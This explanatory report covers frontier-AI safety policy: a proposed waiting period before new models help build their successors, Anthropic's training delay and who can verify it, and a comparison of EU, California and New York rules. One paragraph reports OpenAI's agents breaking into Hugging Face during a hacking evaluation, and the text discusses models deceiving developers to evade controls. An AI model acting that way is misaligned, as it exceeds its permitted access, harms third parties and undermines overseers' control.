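| 1.3 times | 3 days | 14 days | 21 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

Requiring each new model to wait 60 days before it helps build the next is an attractive safety rule because it slows development only a little when the new model is a modest help, and much more when the model is a large advance, which is when testers most need the time. The rule also prevents the fastest kind of runaway process, since a developer could complete at most about six such generations a year, however good the models became.

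The rule would need careful definitions. It applies to models with "significantly" greater capabilities, so a developer might release many small improvements and argue that none of them counts. Work on safety, alignment and security would have to be exempt, as it is under Anthropic's version, or the rule would delay the research it is meant to help. But the boundary of that exemption is unclear, because a better method for grading a model's answers during training might make the model both more honest and more capable.

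Some critics find the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that safety experts said the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control. thezvi supports requiring risk assessments but doubts that anyone can write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game. He asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they were good enough.

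Tech Trenches suspects the plan would suit Anthropic. A company that has just sold $81 billion of shares can easily afford government tests, embedded evaluators and a two- or three-month wait, while a smaller company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with far less money. Tech Trenches also compares the essay with a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have allowed only the Department of Commerce to ask a judge to stop a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

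A regulator with the powers described in the essay could stop a training run because the developer's tests were inadequate. But under the leaked draft, the government would have had to show that a disaster was imminent, and such evidence is rarely available before a release. Amodei now says that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can go beyond, and that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. An Anthropic policy lead had already said in October that the company would change the draft's wording on state laws. Tech Trenches notes that the essay cites no bill text or sponsor for the speed limit.

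### Can anyone check Anthropic's wait and delay?

Anthropic's trial of the waiting period lasts 14 days, a quarter or less of what Amodei recommends for everyone. Global News attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait. If each model makes research 1.3 times as fast, the figures above imply that a 14-day wait would delay research by half a week. Fourteen days is also too short for the four weeks of outside testing that the European code of practice treats as appropriate for most risks.

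In a larger step, the company also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to Mathur, Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. Amodei says only a few months separate the leading American companies, so a six-week delay is substantial. He says Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January.

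Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the delay had happened. Outsiders didn't see the original date and won't see the training start. Anthropic also decides when its preparations are good enough. The objection to the 14-day rule is similar. Amodei doesn't mention anyone who will check which projects used the new model in those two weeks, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research rather than capability research.

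The objection is right about the public, but there is some evidence for the delay. Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October already stated that the company had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can have serious legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. The prospectus can't show whether the original date was realistic, or whether Anthropic would have been ready to train in November anyway.

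METR, as Anthropic's embedded evaluator, could answer much of this. If its remit included the delay and the wait, it could compare the old training schedule with the new one and search the computing records for research jobs that used a new model too early. It could then publish whether Anthropic had kept to the 14 days, without revealing anything about the research. These checks would be much easier than judging how much AI is speeding up the company's work.

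### What the law requires

The United States has no federal law that sets such rules for frontier models, but California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois has taken up the subject in SB 315. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in Europe and sets stricter duties for the most capable ones. Its code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

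| Law | In force | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Time limit for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
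| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The state attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 72 hours |

For a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion, the maximum European penalty would be $1.2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The European law also comes closest to obliging a developer to act on a test result. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and reduce the serious risks they find. The Commission can order further measures and, as a last resort, restrict a model or have it taken off the European market. Under the code, developers should usually bring in independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

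California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it doesn't set a level of safety itself. A company can face a penalty for breaking its own rules. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise about ASL-4, but readers would have been more likely to notice. Developers must also disclose how far they have used outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an outside audit.

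A company can limit its obligations under California's SB 53 by writing one framework to comply with the law and keeping its more ambitious promises in another. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that SB 53 requires, and describes the Preparedness Framework as a record of its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond the law. The instruction to halt development at Critical is in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI ignored it, California probably couldn't penalise the company for breaking its framework, though the law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. According to thezvi, Anthropic also wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

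In other ways, the legal document is broader. It includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, neither of which is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. The law made OpenAI write about manipulation, which it had set aside, but OpenAI does not yet measure it. The company calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may be more useful than testing beforehand.

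These laws cover internal use least. Europe's duties apply when a developer puts a model on the market, so they may not cover a model that only the company's own staff use. California does ask large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. OpenAI applies its legal framework to internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model might get around oversight.

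The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how narrow the duty to report can be. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to draw it out. OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation at the time, but it was designed to test hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the break-in counts.

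Two months later, the White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

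The accord includes an outside auditor, which California's law does not require, but it lacks that law's penalties. If a company signed the accord and never appointed an auditor, no official could use the accord to make it do so. Its shareholders might have a better chance, because a listed company that told investors it had an independent auditor when it didn't could face a claim under securities law, regardless of what it had promised the president.
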